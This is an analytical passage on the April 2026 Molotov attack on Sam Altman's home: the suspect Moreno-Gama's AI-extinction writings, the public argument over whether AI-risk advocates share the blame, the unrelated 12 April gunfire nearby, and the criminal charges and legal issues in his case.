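By then, the police were also dealing with gunfire reported near Altman's home early on Sunday 12 April. Police Chief Derrick Lew said there was no evidence that it was connected to the firebombing.

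## What Moreno-Gama wrote about AI, and the argument over blame

Daniel Moreno-Gama had been discussing human extinction online for months before the 10 April attack. His posts, and an interview he gave in January, show how he came to fear AI and roughly when he began to talk about killing people over it. The weekend of the attack, people began arguing over whether those who warn that AI could end humanity share the blame for what he allegedly did, and the posts and interview were used as evidence in that dispute.

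### How he came to fear extinction

The interview is the most reliable source because the words are undoubtedly his. In late January 2026, he spoke remotely to reporters for *The Last Invention*, a podcast about AI, who published an edited version after his arrest. According to Longview Investigations, the team's newsletter, he was 19 at the time, worked part-time, and took classes at a community college. He got his first iPad at about 10. As a preteen, he watched the conservative commentator Ben Shapiro on YouTube and fought in comment sections under an anonymous username. He later became a fan of the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders.

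Moreno-Gama then found videos by people who warn about AI. He named Eliezer Yudkowsky, Max Tegmark and Connor Leahy, and said their arguments made sense and mostly "didn't have very good responses from the other side". He came to believe that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work, would probably end the human race. He thought that if more people knew what he knew, they would work together to stop it.

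It is less certain that Moreno-Gama wrote the six long posts that appeared between January and March on a Substack newsletter in his name. When reporters asked about the account on 13 April, Matt Cobo of the FBI said investigators still had work to do on that material, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). Several outlets have treated the posts as his, and the views in them match those in the interview.

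The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction fears* (2026) quotes at length from one of them, "A Eulogy for Man". Its author reasoned that when a more advanced civilization meets a less advanced one, conquest and genocide often follow, so people should not knowingly build something more advanced than themselves. He blamed "a few insecure men at the top" for making that choice for everyone. This common comparison proves less than he thought. Human conquerors wanted land, labor and gold, and their history can't settle whether an advanced AI would have goals that conflict with human survival, a question on which researchers disagree.

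The San Francisco Chronicle reviewed Moreno-Gama's essays and forum posts and reported that he accused Altman and other technology leaders of lacking morals and gambling with humanity's future. eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'* adds that he called the path of AI development "a race to the grave" and that his tone hardened over time.

### When his language turned toward action

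The first known sign came on 3 December 2025, when Moreno-Gama wrote "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act" on PauseAI's server (a group of chat channels) on the platform Discord. He used the name "Butlerian Jihadist", after the crusade against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. A moderator warned him that calls for violence would lead to a ban, according to The Decoder. The message was ambiguous, since "act" could also have meant joining a protest.

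By late January he had become much more explicit. He joined the online forum of Stop AI, a smaller group that wants to end the development of advanced AI, and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Stop AI said it told him yes and that he then stopped posting. A reporter from *The Last Invention* saw the question and messaged him privately to ask what he meant. He replied that he was interested in "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs". He was referring to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors charged with murdering the health insurance executive Brian Thompson in 2024.

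In the interview that followed, Moreno-Gama was more guarded. When the host asked whether people should stop extinction by whatever means necessary, he paused for a long time and said, "no comment". Asked whether someone should kill Altman, he said no, because "one person is not really gonna do that much of a dent". He said he disagreed with what Mangione did but found it interesting that many people "were able to excuse it".

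Moreno-Gama was talking about attacks on executives more than two months before the firebombing. "A Eulogy for Man", from the same period, praised a "Warrior" who is willing to kill for his ideas, urged readers to follow the spirit of that figure and of a "Martyr", and hoped to see them again "in a different life". It now looks like a farewell, but the published passages mention no target or plan, and a reader at the time could have taken it for overwrought philosophy. The clearest warning was the private message to a reporter, which neither campaign group would have seen.

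### What PauseAI, Stop AI and Discord said

Some commentators called Moreno-Gama a PauseAI activist after his arrest. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemns the attack and denies that he was one. The group said he had joined its public server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. It said he had never held a role, joined a campaign, attended an event or received support from the group.

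PauseAI said that none of the 34 messages explicitly called for violence, but that its moderators had flagged one as ambiguous and warned him. It did not say which one, though the December post about midnight fits the description.

PauseAI banned him after news of the attack broke. A moderator began deleting his messages, as was usual after a ban, but PauseAI stopped the deletions when it realized investigators might need them. Outsiders therefore have to rely partly on PauseAI's account of what he wrote there, though none of the messages news outlets have quoted contradicts it.

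Discord banned him from the whole platform for "off-platform behavior", according to *'If I am going to advocate for others to kill and commit crimes'* (Rodriguez, Lozano and Oyekanmi, 14 April 2026). That wording suggests the company acted because of the alleged attack rather than anything he had posted.

In November 2025, OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, had threatened to "murder people" at the company's offices. Goldman (2026) reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that Kirchner had disappeared after allegedly assaulting another of the group's leaders in a dispute in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. He was still missing in mid-April 2026. Stop AI said it had removed both of its co-founders in 2025 and had always been nonviolent.

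Both men had earlier belonged to PauseAI. Holly Elmore, who leads the separate organization PauseAI US, told Goldman that she "kicked them out" because they wanted to break the law in their protests. These accounts don't connect Kirchner with Moreno-Gama, but the episode had already led people to ask whether the movement had a violent fringe.

### Altman's blog post and the New Yorker profile

Altman responded on his personal blog on the afternoon of the attack. He posted a photograph of his husband and their toddler in the hope that it "might dissuade the next person from throwing a Molotov cocktail at our ...". He wrote that the device had bounced off the house, but surveillance stills in the criminal complaint show it landing on a gate.

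Much of Altman's post was conciliatory. He wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and that much of the criticism of his industry came from sincere concern. He admitted that he was conflict-averse and had mishandled his dispute with OpenAI's former board. He argued that no small group of companies should control AI, and compared the urge to be the one who controls AGI to the "ring of power" in Tolkien's novels. He ended by asking people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics" and to have "fewer explosions in fewer homes, figuratively and literally".

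In the controversial passage, Altman responded to a long investigation of him that *The New Yorker* had published a few days earlier, based on more than 100 interviews. According to Feiner, in *The attacks on Sam Altman are a warning for the AI world*, it reported that many people who had worked with Altman distrusted him. One former board member told the magazine that Altman had an almost "sociopathic lack of concern" for the consequences of deceiving people. Altman called the article "incendiary". He wrote that he had brushed aside someone's warning that it made things more dangerous for him, and that he now thought he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives".

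He soon took back the adjective, telling a critic on X, "That was a bad word choice and i wish i hadn't used it." He also said it had been a tough day. In the reply, he did not say whether he still thought the article had put him in danger.

The profile of Altman probably had little to do with the attack. In January, more than two months before it appeared, Moreno-Gama had already talked about attacking technology executives. He said in the January interview that he feared extinction, while the profile was mainly about Altman's honesty. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, also doubted that the article mattered. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, he guessed that the trigger was anxiety about Mythos, a powerful new model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. But Anthropic announced Mythos only in the week of the attack, long after Moreno-Gama had begun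 talking about violence, so the timing counts against that guess too.

Altman's appeal for calm also drew criticism because of his own past statements. In Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, asked who had first inflamed the debate. Newton cited Altman's statements about extinction and a 2025 podcast in which Altman compared work on superhuman AI to the Manhattan Project. Other AI leaders had used similar language. Elon Musk said in 2014 that "we are summoning the demon", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that "humanity needs to wake up".

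Newton accepted Altman's argument that people should work through the democratic process, but pointed out that OpenAI had lobbied against a California AI safety bill and tried to weaken the European Union's AI Act. That is a fair criticism of the company, but it doesn't make the request for calm wrong. Newton also said that Altman's past warnings were no reason to attack him.

### Who blamed whom

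On Sunday 12 April, the White House AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, wrote on X that "doomers", a dismissive word for people who expect AI to cause catastrophe, should look at "what they have helped incite". He said it was not enough for them to condemn the attack, which he called "the logical outcome" of the message in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone.

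OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, was milder, telling the San Francisco Standard that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences". He also said AI companies need to do a "much better job" of talking about the technology, according to Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'*.

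Jason Wolfe, a colleague of Lehane's who works on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), objected publicly. He wrote that it was bad for public debate to lump all AI critics together as doomers and suggest that they should not voice their concerns. After reading Lehane's remarks in full, he softened his criticism, saying Lehane had been clear that people had legitimate reasons to ask questions. Duffy reported both posts in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly of the anti-AI movement*.

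District Attorney Brooke Jenkins asked the country to reflect on "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI but did not say whose rhetoric she meant. The phrase could apply to Yudkowsky, Altman or the people on social media who cheered the attack.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes a newsletter critical of AI alarm, made the most developed case against the movement. She argued that Moreno-Gama had gone through "a long radicalization process" and that "apocalyptic AI rhetoric" can radicalize young, anxious people looking for purpose, even if nobody calls for violence. She told Goldman that the November lockdown at OpenAI had been a warning sign.

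Tech Policy Press, a site about technology and democracy, published a similar argument and drew a comparison to Ted Kaczynski, the American who mailed bombs for nearly 20 years. Kaczynski believed that technological society was heading for disaster and had to be destroyed first. The comparison shows that such a belief can accompany violence, but Kaczynski called for destruction in his writing, while Yudkowsky and PauseAI want governments to pass laws and sign treaties. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, drew the same distinction and said it was easy to conflate these groups.

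Some people in the movement have gone beyond warnings, however. Garry's List, an opinion site hostile to the movement, quoted a filmed remark in which a spokesperson for the Center for AI Safety urged people to go to AI labs and "burn them down". It also quoted a PauseAI leader as saying that an Anthropic researcher "deserves whatever is coming to her". If those quotations are fair, they are much worse than the title of Yudkowsky's book, and the groups' general condemnations of violence don't excuse them. There is no evidence that Moreno-Gama heard either remark.

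The groups condemned the attack within days. Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI and is PauseAI's largest single funder. In *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026), he called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible." PauseAI accused "a handful of commentators" of using the attack to discredit peaceful campaigners. It argued that without organized movements, frightened people would act alone, with nobody urging restraint.

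That last argument is plausible in general, but Moreno-Gama is a poor example. He had access to PauseAI's peaceful campaigns for two years and took part in none of them. The group may well have steered other people away from violence, but nobody can count the attacks it may have prevented.

Agustín Covarrubias, co-director of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, did not think it appropriate to blame the AI safety community. But he told The Philadelphia Inquirer that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as a justification for extreme action, and that preventing this needs "active, ongoing effort". His view seems about right, and it means the movement has to do more than condemn each attack after it happens.

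### What one case can show about cause

Wright (2026), a journalist, pointed out in *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack* that much of the dispute confuses two questions. One is whether a speaker is morally responsible when a listener commits a crime the speaker never encouraged. Wright thought the answer was obviously no. The other is whether certain speech makes such crimes more likely. It can do so even when the speaker is blameless, and knowing this can help careful people choose their words.

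Since the Supreme Court's 1969 decision in *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, American governments can punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speaker intends to provoke imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. A book that warns of extinction and calls for a treaty falls far short of that standard. So Krishnan can't have meant incitement in the legal sense when he said that the doomers had "helped incite" the attack.

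The critics have some evidence that arguments about AI risk helped cause Moreno-Gama's attack. He said that Yudkowsky, Tegmark and Leahy had drawn him into the subject. Without their arguments, or similar ones from somebody else, he might never have come to fear extinction from AI, and would then have had no obvious reason to travel to Altman's home.

But the interview doesn't show that those writers led Moreno-Gama from fear to violence. When he described what he wanted to do, he used Mangione's name. He had noticed that many people excused the killing of an insurance executive, a crime unrelated to AI. Two AI groups had told him that talk of violence would get him banned. The evidence suggests that he took his fear from AI safety advocates and his model for action from elsewhere, although a few messages and one interview can't show everything that influenced him.

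Wright suggested that some people who fear AI are also influenced by seeing rich companies block any attempt to regulate it, and may conclude that they have no say through ordinary politics. He noted that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had given $50 million to a political group that opposes many AI regulations. Wright saw no reason to think Yudkowsky's arguments were a bigger cause than this perception. In Moreno-Gama's case, there is more evidence for Yudkowsky's influence, because he named Yudkowsky in the interview and does not mention Brockman or lobbying in the published extracts.

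Defenders of the movement could point out that very many people have heard that AI might cause extinction, and almost none of them have attacked anyone. This shows that the message alone is not enough to make someone violent, but it could still have an effect. Most smokers never get lung cancer, yet researchers learned that smoking causes it by comparing rates among many smokers and nonsmokers. They couldn't make such a comparison with a single suspect. Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) noted that there was "no clear trend of AI-related violence" at the time, so there were few other cases to compare with his.

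Mowshowitz made a distinction that is more useful than either side's general claims. He thought people who believe that superhuman AI would kill everyone should say so, because that is a statement of cause and effect. But he wanted them to stop calling AI developers "murderers" or "evil", and to stop saying that the companies "brought this on themselves". The warning describes a danger that a law could address, while the accusations present people as deserving punishment. "A Eulogy for Man" contains both, since it warns about the danger of AI and then blames "insecure men" for it.

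### Whether fear of extinction justifies an attack

Krishnan's phrase "the logical outcome" is a stronger claim than saying that frightening talk can drive an unstable person to violence. It implies that someone who accepts the premise and reasons correctly would attack Altman's home.

Some supporters of rapid AI development made the same inference as a taunt. Mowshowitz collected examples, including one user who asked Elmore why she didn't "go bomb a data center" if stopping AI was so important. Others said people who feared extinction were cowards for condemning violence. Anyone worried about how words affect impressionable young people should worry about these taunts too, because they imply to a frightened believer that sincerity requires violence.

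The inference is also wrong. To get from "AI may kill everyone" to an attack on one executive, a person has to believe that the attack would make extinction less likely, and there is little reason to think it would. OpenAI's board removed Altman for a few days in 2023, and the company went on to build more powerful models. If OpenAI closed, its researchers could move to Anthropic, Google or a Chinese company, and the chips would go to other buyers. Yudkowsky has argued for years that only an international ban that governments enforce everywhere could work. Mowshowitz linked to Yudkowsky's latest essay on the subject, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*.

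When Moreno-Gama remarked in January that one person would not make much of a dent, he was raising a practical objection to killing Altman, not a moral one. He seems to have tried to get around it by urging others to follow his example in "Your Last Warning", the document police found on him in April. But that plan could have worked only if there were a long campaign of killings across several companies and countries, and if governments responded by restraining AI instead of protecting its developers.

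Soares argued that "high stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones." An attack might have a small chance of slowing AI down, but it might also turn the public and politicians against the laws that could stop it. The enormous value of human survival multiplies both probabilities. If backlash is more likely than delay, higher stakes only make the attack a worse idea, so a tiny chance of delaying AI isn't always worth taking, even when everyone's life is at stake.

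It is harder to establish how much violence harms a cause than the movement's leaders suggest. Doug McAdam, a Stanford sociologist who studies social movements, told Duffy that a violent fringe can make a movement's moderates look more credible, and that the movement against AI was gaining "visibility and leverage" even as people criticized its fringe. He was describing a historical pattern and did not endorse the attack. But his observation means that the claim that violence would backfire is a prediction, and a determined person could persuade himself that his own attack would be an exception.

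For that reason, the case against violence can't rest on strategy alone. Garry's List complained that Yudkowsky's answer was strategic rather than moral. In response to this kind of complaint, Mowshowitz said that writers dwell on whether violence works because nearly everyone already agrees it is wrong, and that it would be wrong even if it worked. He was right on both points. Someone who has convinced himself that the world is ending is a poor judge of whether killing a particular man would save it, and a rule against murder is most useful when he is sure the killing would work.

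## 12 April: the gunfire outside Altman's home

Early on Sunday 12 April 2026, two days after the Molotov cocktail attack, a car stopped outside Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and a passenger apparently fired a gun out of the window. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested two people that day, but before the end of the month both were free and neither faced a charge. Many news outlets called the gunfire a second attack on Altman, but OpenAI said it had nothing to do with him.

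### The two police accounts

Almost everything known about the gunfire comes from two police documents. One is the initial police report, which the San Francisco Standard, a local news site, described in a story that other outlets repeated. The other is *SFPD Arrests Suspects involved in Shooting #26-044* (2026), a press release the San Francisco Police Department issued at 4:30 that afternoon.

| | Initial police report, as the Standard described it | Press release |
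|---|---|---|
| Time | Car stopped at about 1:40 a.m. | Officers responded at about 2:56 a.m. |
| Car | A Honda sedan passed the property, came back and stopped | A vehicle with two occupants "drove past a residence" |
| Gunfire | The passenger reached out of the window and appeared to fire one round | "Possible shots fired" |
| Place | Altman's property | A residence in Russian Hill |
| Evidence | Surveillance video, and security staff who heard a gunshot | None described |
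| Motive | None reported | None given |

The accounts are compatible, but the release is much vaguer, even though detectives had by then traced the car through its owner, arrested two people and searched a home. Police may have left out Altman's name to protect the privacy of whoever lived at the residence, but that would not explain the word "possible". They probably believed that someone had fired a gun, since they titled the release a "Shooting" and arrested the pair for firing one.

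Three news outlets paraphrased the same story in the Standard but differed on where the passenger aimed. Engadget's *Two suspects have been arrested for allegedly shooting at Sam Altman's house* (2026) says the passenger appeared to fire "at" one side of the property. The Next Web's *Two arrested after gunfire near Sam Altman’s home, days after Molotov attack* (2026) says the passenger appeared to fire "on" that side, which gives the car's position but not the gun's direction. Hoodline (2026) wrote only that the round went out of the window.

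The difference matters because someone with a hand out of a car window can fire into the air as easily as at a house. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's San Francisco home hit by drive-by shooting* reports that cameras captured the whole incident. The video might show where the shot was aimed, but police do not appear to have released it. They also did not announce finding a bullet hole or a spent cartridge at the property.

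### Why reports give two different times

The two times probably refer to different events. The car stopped at about 1:40 a.m., and officers responded at about 2:56. SFist also put the police response just before 3 a.m. But The Next Web said officers responded to reports of gunfire "at around 1:40am", which could suggest that they arrived within minutes.

That gap of an hour and a quarter is surprisingly long for a house that someone had firebombed two days earlier. Neither the police nor OpenAI has said when the call to police came in. Security staff may have called promptly and waited for officers, or they may have checked the video first, perhaps because they did not initially think anyone was shooting at the house.

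### OpenAI's denial and the "second attack"

On the morning of 13 April, an OpenAI spokesperson told Fox News (2026) that the incident was unrelated and had no connection to Altman, and that there was no indication anyone had been targeting his home.

Hoodline, citing the police, reported that OpenAI had told investigators much the same thing. The press release contains no such statement, so Hoodline may have taken it from another police comment or confused it with what the company told the press. If OpenAI did say it to detectives, its denial would be more credible, since a company has more reason to be careful with detectives than with reporters.

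OpenAI had confirmed the firebombing on the day it happened, so it was not in the habit of hiding attacks on its chief executive, though it might have wanted to play down the gunfire to reassure employees or avoid encouraging imitators. It was also well placed to learn what had happened, because Altman's security team had supplied much of the evidence. However, the spokesperson gave no reasons for the denial, which weakens it.

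Some of the most alarming headlines came before OpenAI's statement. ABC News published *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home struck by gunfire* (Shapiro, 2026) early on Monday and attributed the headline's claim to police, but police had not said in their release that a bullet struck any building. Shapiro also acknowledged that it was unclear whether the suspects had deliberately targeted Altman's home.

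The Washington Examiner's *Two suspects arrested for allegedly targeting OpenAI CEO’s home after last attack* (2026) followed a few hours later. "Allegedly" is misleading because it implies that the authorities had accused the two people of targeting Altman. Further down, the newspaper noted that police had mentioned neither Altman nor a motive.

News outlets continued to report a second attack after the denial. On Tuesday, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *After attacks on Sam Altman’s home, experts see parallels* that the home "was attacked twice in three days", though he attributed an anti-AI motive only to the first incident. Global News' *Attempted murder charge laid in attack on OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home* (2026) carried a video titled "targeted in 2nd attack in 2 days". Hoodline counted three incidents at the same address, but there had been only two. It may have been including the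 attempt on OpenAI's headquarters, which is elsewhere in the city.

Other outlets were more careful. Engadget wrote that the house "may have been the target of a second attack", and The Next Web called any link between the two events "formally unresolved". The Daily Wire's *AI-Related Violence Spikes, CEO Targeted* included the condition "if the incident is confirmed to be connected to Altman", but its headline implied that the connection was established.

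Gizmodo's *Sam Altman’s Home Allegedly Attacked for a Second Time* (2026) shows how little new information reporters could get. The police did not answer Gizmodo's questions that Monday. OpenAI sent it a statement condemning violence against anyone in the AI debate, but the statement as published did not mention the gunfire.

### What the arrests were for

Police booked both people for negligent discharge under section 246.3 of the California Penal Code. The offense requires a person to fire a gun on purpose, in a grossly negligent way that could injure or kill someone, so a gun that goes off when its owner drops it would not normally qualify. Lawmakers wrote the law with celebratory gunfire in mind, and someone who fires into the air at a New Year's party could be guilty without wanting to hit anything.

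Maliciously shooting at an inhabited house is a more serious offense under California's section 246. It carries up to seven years in prison, compared with up to three for negligent discharge. Another law covers shooting at a person from a vehicle. The release mentions neither offense, although police knew by then that the car had been outside a residence.

Their choice is evidence against a deliberate attack, particularly since the same department had booked Moreno-Gama on suspicion of attempted murder two days earlier, within hours of his arrest. But it does not rule one out, because the California Supreme Court held in 2009 that anyone who commits the more serious offense of shooting at an inhabited house also commits negligent discharge. Police may have chosen the offense they could support that afternoon and left prosecutors to decide whether the evidence justified a more serious charge.

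The case against each person is also unclear. The Standard reported that a passenger fired one round, and police booked both occupants without saying which one was the passenger. To convict the driver, prosecutors would generally have to prove that the driver knowingly helped or encouraged the shooter.

Officers found three guns while searching a home in San Francisco. Police did not say whether any of them had fired the shot, and the release lists no offense for possessing them illegally. The seizure alone does not show that Altman was the target, because a search could have the same result if someone who owned guns lawfully had fired one recklessly.

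Fox News and Engadget wrote that the two suspects had been "charged", but the police wrote only that they had been "booked". Booking is the jail's record of an arrest. Prosecutors file charges in court later, if they decide they have enough evidence.

### Release without charge

A suspect held in jail must be charged and brought before a judge within 48 hours or released, according to Mission Local's (2026) coverage of an unrelated San Francisco shooting. California does not count Sundays toward the 48 hours, so prosecutors had until about the middle of the week to act on the 12 April arrests.

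The two were still in custody on Monday, according to The Next Web. Later in April, Metro Weekly's *Sam Altman’s Home Firebombed, Then Shot At Days Later* (2026) reported that they had been released without formal charges. The District Attorney's office told the magazine that the investigation was continuing.

Neither the police nor prosecutors appear to have announced anything more by early December 2026. There is no public record of a charge against either person, an explanation of why the car stopped there, or a decision to close the case. Prosecutors generally have three years to charge negligent discharge, so they could still bring that charge.

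Investigators sometimes release suspects they haven't cleared. In the unrelated case, a police source told Mission Local that investigators had probably hoped to find more evidence after making the arrest. Something similar may have happened here, or the two may have given an explanation that satisfied detectives. Nothing in the public record makes one possibility more likely than the other, but prosecutors would probably have filed charges if detectives had found a plan to attack Altman.

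No evidence has emerged of a link to Moreno-Gama either. He had been in custody since Friday morning, so he could not have been in the car. SFist's June article about the unidentified woman who had called his hotel did not mention the 12 April arrests.

The hotel housekeeper found the gun in Moreno-Gama's room on 12 April, the same day that police seized three guns from the home they searched. The discoveries were separate, and no report connects the weapons.

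### Whether it was an attack on Altman

The car's movements are the best evidence that the gunfire was aimed at Altman's home. It passed the property, came back within minutes, according to The Daily Beast, and stopped in front of it before the passenger apparently fired. That looks more deliberate than a shot from a passing car. The home had also been in the news all weekend, so someone who disliked Altman could have got the idea from the firebombing.

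But people turn around and stop for many reasons, and some may have come to look at the house because it was in the news. Someone could have done that and then fired a gun out of bravado, without meaning to hurt Altman or damage the property. That would still be dangerous and probably criminal, but it would be different from trying to kill him.

The timing looks less remarkable given the security at the house. Altman had guards and cameras, and the guards were presumably on high alert after Friday. If a passenger had fired a single round outside another house at 1:40 in the morning, the neighbors might have mistaken it for a firework, and there might have been no video of the license plate. Gunfire outside Altman's home was much more likely to lead to arrests and national news.

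The video and the guards' accounts make it likely that someone fired a gun outside the home. The public accounts don't establish which way the gun was pointed or report any damage, so it is unproven that the passenger fired at the house. Calling the gunfire an attack on Altman would also require evidence that the shooter meant to harm or frighten him, and none has been made public. OpenAI's denial, the offense police chose and the release without charge all suggest that it wasn't an attack on him, though none is conclusive.

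## The criminal case against Moreno-Gama, April to December 2026

California and federal prosecutors each charged Daniel Moreno-Gama on 13 April, three days after the attacks on Altman's home and OpenAI's headquarters. He has pleaded not guilty to the state charges, which could bring a life sentence. Neither case appears to have reached trial by early December 2026. The main dispute is whether he meant to kill anyone, and his lawyers say prosecutors have treated damage to a gate as attempted murder.

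### The charges

The San Francisco District Attorney's office filed eleven counts, eight for the attack on the home and three for the attempt on the headquarters. Federal prosecutors filed two more. The state maximums below for each count come from the California Penal Code.

| Charge | Place | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted murder (two counts) | Home | Life if premeditated, otherwise nine years |
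| Igniting a destructive device with intent to murder | Home | Life |
| Possessing a destructive device with intent to injure | Home | Seven years |
| Possessing a destructive device in a public place | Home | Six years |
| Arson of a gate | Home | Three years |
| Attempted arson | Home and headquarters (one count each) | Three years each |
| Possessing an incendiary device or flammable material | Home and headquarters (one count each) | Three years each |
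| Attempted criminal threats | Headquarters | 18 months |
| Federal: attempted destruction of property | Both, as the complaint describes it | 20 years, with a minimum of five |
| Federal: possessing an unregistered firearm | Both, as the complaint describes it | Ten years |

District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said the state charges carry 19 years to life, according to the Associated Press. A life sentence would include the possibility of parole. The three counts that could bring a life sentence all require proof that Moreno-Gama intended to kill, so jurors who doubted that he did would probably not convict him on any of them. He could still go to prison for years on the other counts.

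Prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempted criminal threats, although security guards said that he did threaten them. In California, a threat is a completed crime only if it puts the victim in sustained fear. Prosecutors may have doubted that they could prove the guards were afraid for long.

### Why a firebomb counts as a firearm

Congress passed the National Firearms Act in 1934 to control machine guns and similar weapons through taxes and registration, and extended it to bombs and other "destructive devices" in 1968. Under the provisions Villalobos quoted in the federal complaint, it is a crime to possess a firearm that is not registered to you, and "firearm" includes destructive devices, including incendiary ones. The federal firearms bureau confirmed that Moreno-Gama had nothing registered.

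In practice nobody registers a Molotov cocktail, so the law works as a ban. This is probably the easiest of all the charges to prove, because prosecutors could rely on the devices that police found on Moreno-Gama at the headquarters. They would have to show that he knew what the devices were, but not that he threw anything or wanted to hurt anyone.

The other federal charge is more complicated, because the statute covers only property used in interstate commerce or in an activity that affects it. In *Jones v. United States* (2000), the Supreme Court considered the case of a man who had thrown a Molotov cocktail into his cousin's house in Indiana. The justices unanimously held that the statute does not cover an owner-occupied home that nobody uses for business.

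That ruling could be a problem for prosecutors if they rely on the fire at Altman's gate. Villalobos wrote that OpenAI operates in interstate commerce but made no such claim about Altman's two residences. Unless prosecutors can show that either home was used for business, they would have to rely on the headquarters, where no fire has been reported. The statute also covers attempts, so the kerosene, the lighter and the blows to the glass doors might be enough. The guards' account of what Moreno-Gama said there would then matter much more, because it is the most direct evidence that he planned to burn the building.

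### How both cases can run at once

The Constitution forbids trying someone twice for the same offense. However, the Supreme Court treats the federal government and each state as separate sovereigns with their own laws, so one act can be an offense against both. The court reaffirmed this rule in *Gamble v. United States* in 2019.

California gives defendants more protection against a second prosecution than the Constitution requires. Under section 656 of its Penal Code, the state generally cannot convict someone for an act if a federal court has already convicted or acquitted them for it. If a federal jury reached a verdict on the firebombing first, Moreno-Gama's lawyers could therefore argue that it barred some of the state counts. A federal verdict on only the headquarters would be much less likely to affect the attempted murder charges.

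The Justice Department also has a policy against prosecuting the same conduct after a state trial, unless that trial left a substantial federal interest unaddressed. It would make sense for California to go first, since its charges are more serious, but neither office appears to have announced which case will be tried first.

### What the domestic terrorism label would change

U.S. Attorney Craig Missakian promised to treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence supports it, but doing so would not by itself add a charge. Federal law defines domestic terrorism as dangerous crimes in the United States that appear intended to intimidate civilians or coerce a government. Congress has never made it a general offense with its own penalty. The label mostly affects how the FBI investigates and how prosecutors argue for a sentence.

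The terrorism adjustment in the federal sentencing guidelines could make a large difference to the sentence. It applies if the defendant committed or meant to promote one of a list of crimes and aimed to influence a government by intimidation or coercion, or to retaliate against it. The property destruction charge is on the list, but the firearm charge is not. With the adjustment, a judge treats even a first-time offender as having the worst category of criminal record, and the recommended range starts at 17 and a half years. The guidelines are advisory, and the adjustment could not raise the 20-year maximum.

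Moreno-Gama's lawyers say he has no criminal history, so that rule would affect him badly. But prosecutors would have to show that he was targeting government policy, and the published parts of his document concern AI executives and investors.

A ruling in the case of Luigi Mangione, whom Moreno-Gama had mentioned in January, suggests that this could be hard. In September 2025, a New York judge dismissed the state terrorism charges against Mangione because the evidence did not show that he had meant to intimidate the public or coerce the government. New York's law has similar wording, but the ruling does not bind a federal judge. Moreno-Gama's call for others to kill is better evidence that he wanted to frighten a group of people, but the federal adjustment concerns governments.

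### Whether he intended to kill

To prove attempted murder in California, prosecutors must show that the defendant took a direct step toward killing someone and intended to kill that person. This can make attempted murder harder to prove than murder, which does not always require intent to kill. A man who sets fire to a house knowing that people inside might die, and not caring, can be guilty of murder if one of them does, but if everyone survives, he is guilty of attempted murder only if he intended to kill someone.

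Lighting and throwing a firebomb at a home would be a direct enough step. It doesn't matter that the attack failed or whether Altman was there, since a person can attempt to kill someone who turns out to be elsewhere. By 5 May, when Moreno-Gama entered his plea, officials still had not said whether Altman was home at the time of the attack, according to Newsday (2026).

The evidence that he intended to kill Altman is strong. His document referred to having killed or attempted to kill Altman, and the letter in it implied that Altman would need a miracle to survive. Prosecutors said in court filings that he traveled from Texas after writing it, according to KTVU's *Man accused of Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman held*. Proving that would also help them show premeditation.

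At a bail hearing in May, Assistant District Attorney Heather Trevisan said Moreno-Gama had spent weeks planning to rent a car, get a gun and ammunition, drive to California, find Altman and buy kerosene. She argued that he wanted to kill the people in the house or "to flush them out and kill them when they left the house", according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home*.

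The second half of that theory is doubtful. To kill people as they fled the fire, he would have had to wait for them, but according to the complaint, he threw one device and ran away. The gun prosecutors say he brought was apparently still in his hotel room.

Diamond Ward, Moreno-Gama's public defender, based her "property crime" argument on the lack of injuries and the limited damage to a gate. Those facts bear on his intent, though neither is a defense to attempted murder. He threw one device, it landed on a driveway gate, and he still had other incendiary devices when police arrested him. Ward could argue that someone determined to kill the people inside would have done more to set the house on fire. Prosecutors could answer that he missed and was saving the other devices for OpenAI.

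Given what he wrote, the prosecutors' explanation is more convincing. Even if Ward won on intent, her phrase would be too mild for the remaining case, because throwing a lit firebomb at a house where people may be asleep endangers them whatever the thrower wants. One of the remaining counts also alleges intent to injure someone.

The second attempted murder count, for the security guard, looks weaker. The California Supreme Court has held since 2002 that intent to kill one person does not transfer to another in an attempted murder case, so prosecutors must prove that Moreno-Gama intended to kill the guard too. The District Attorney's office alleges that he meant to murder Altman "and anyone in the house at the time", but the published parts of his document do not mention guards, and officials have not said whether the guard was in the house.

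Prosecutors could also use California's "kill zone" theory, which applies when someone intends to kill everyone around a target to make sure the target dies. A typical example is blowing up an airliner to kill one passenger. In 2019, the court limited the theory to cases in which that intent is the only reasonable reading of the evidence. Prosecutors would have difficulty showing this from one firebomb on top of a gate.

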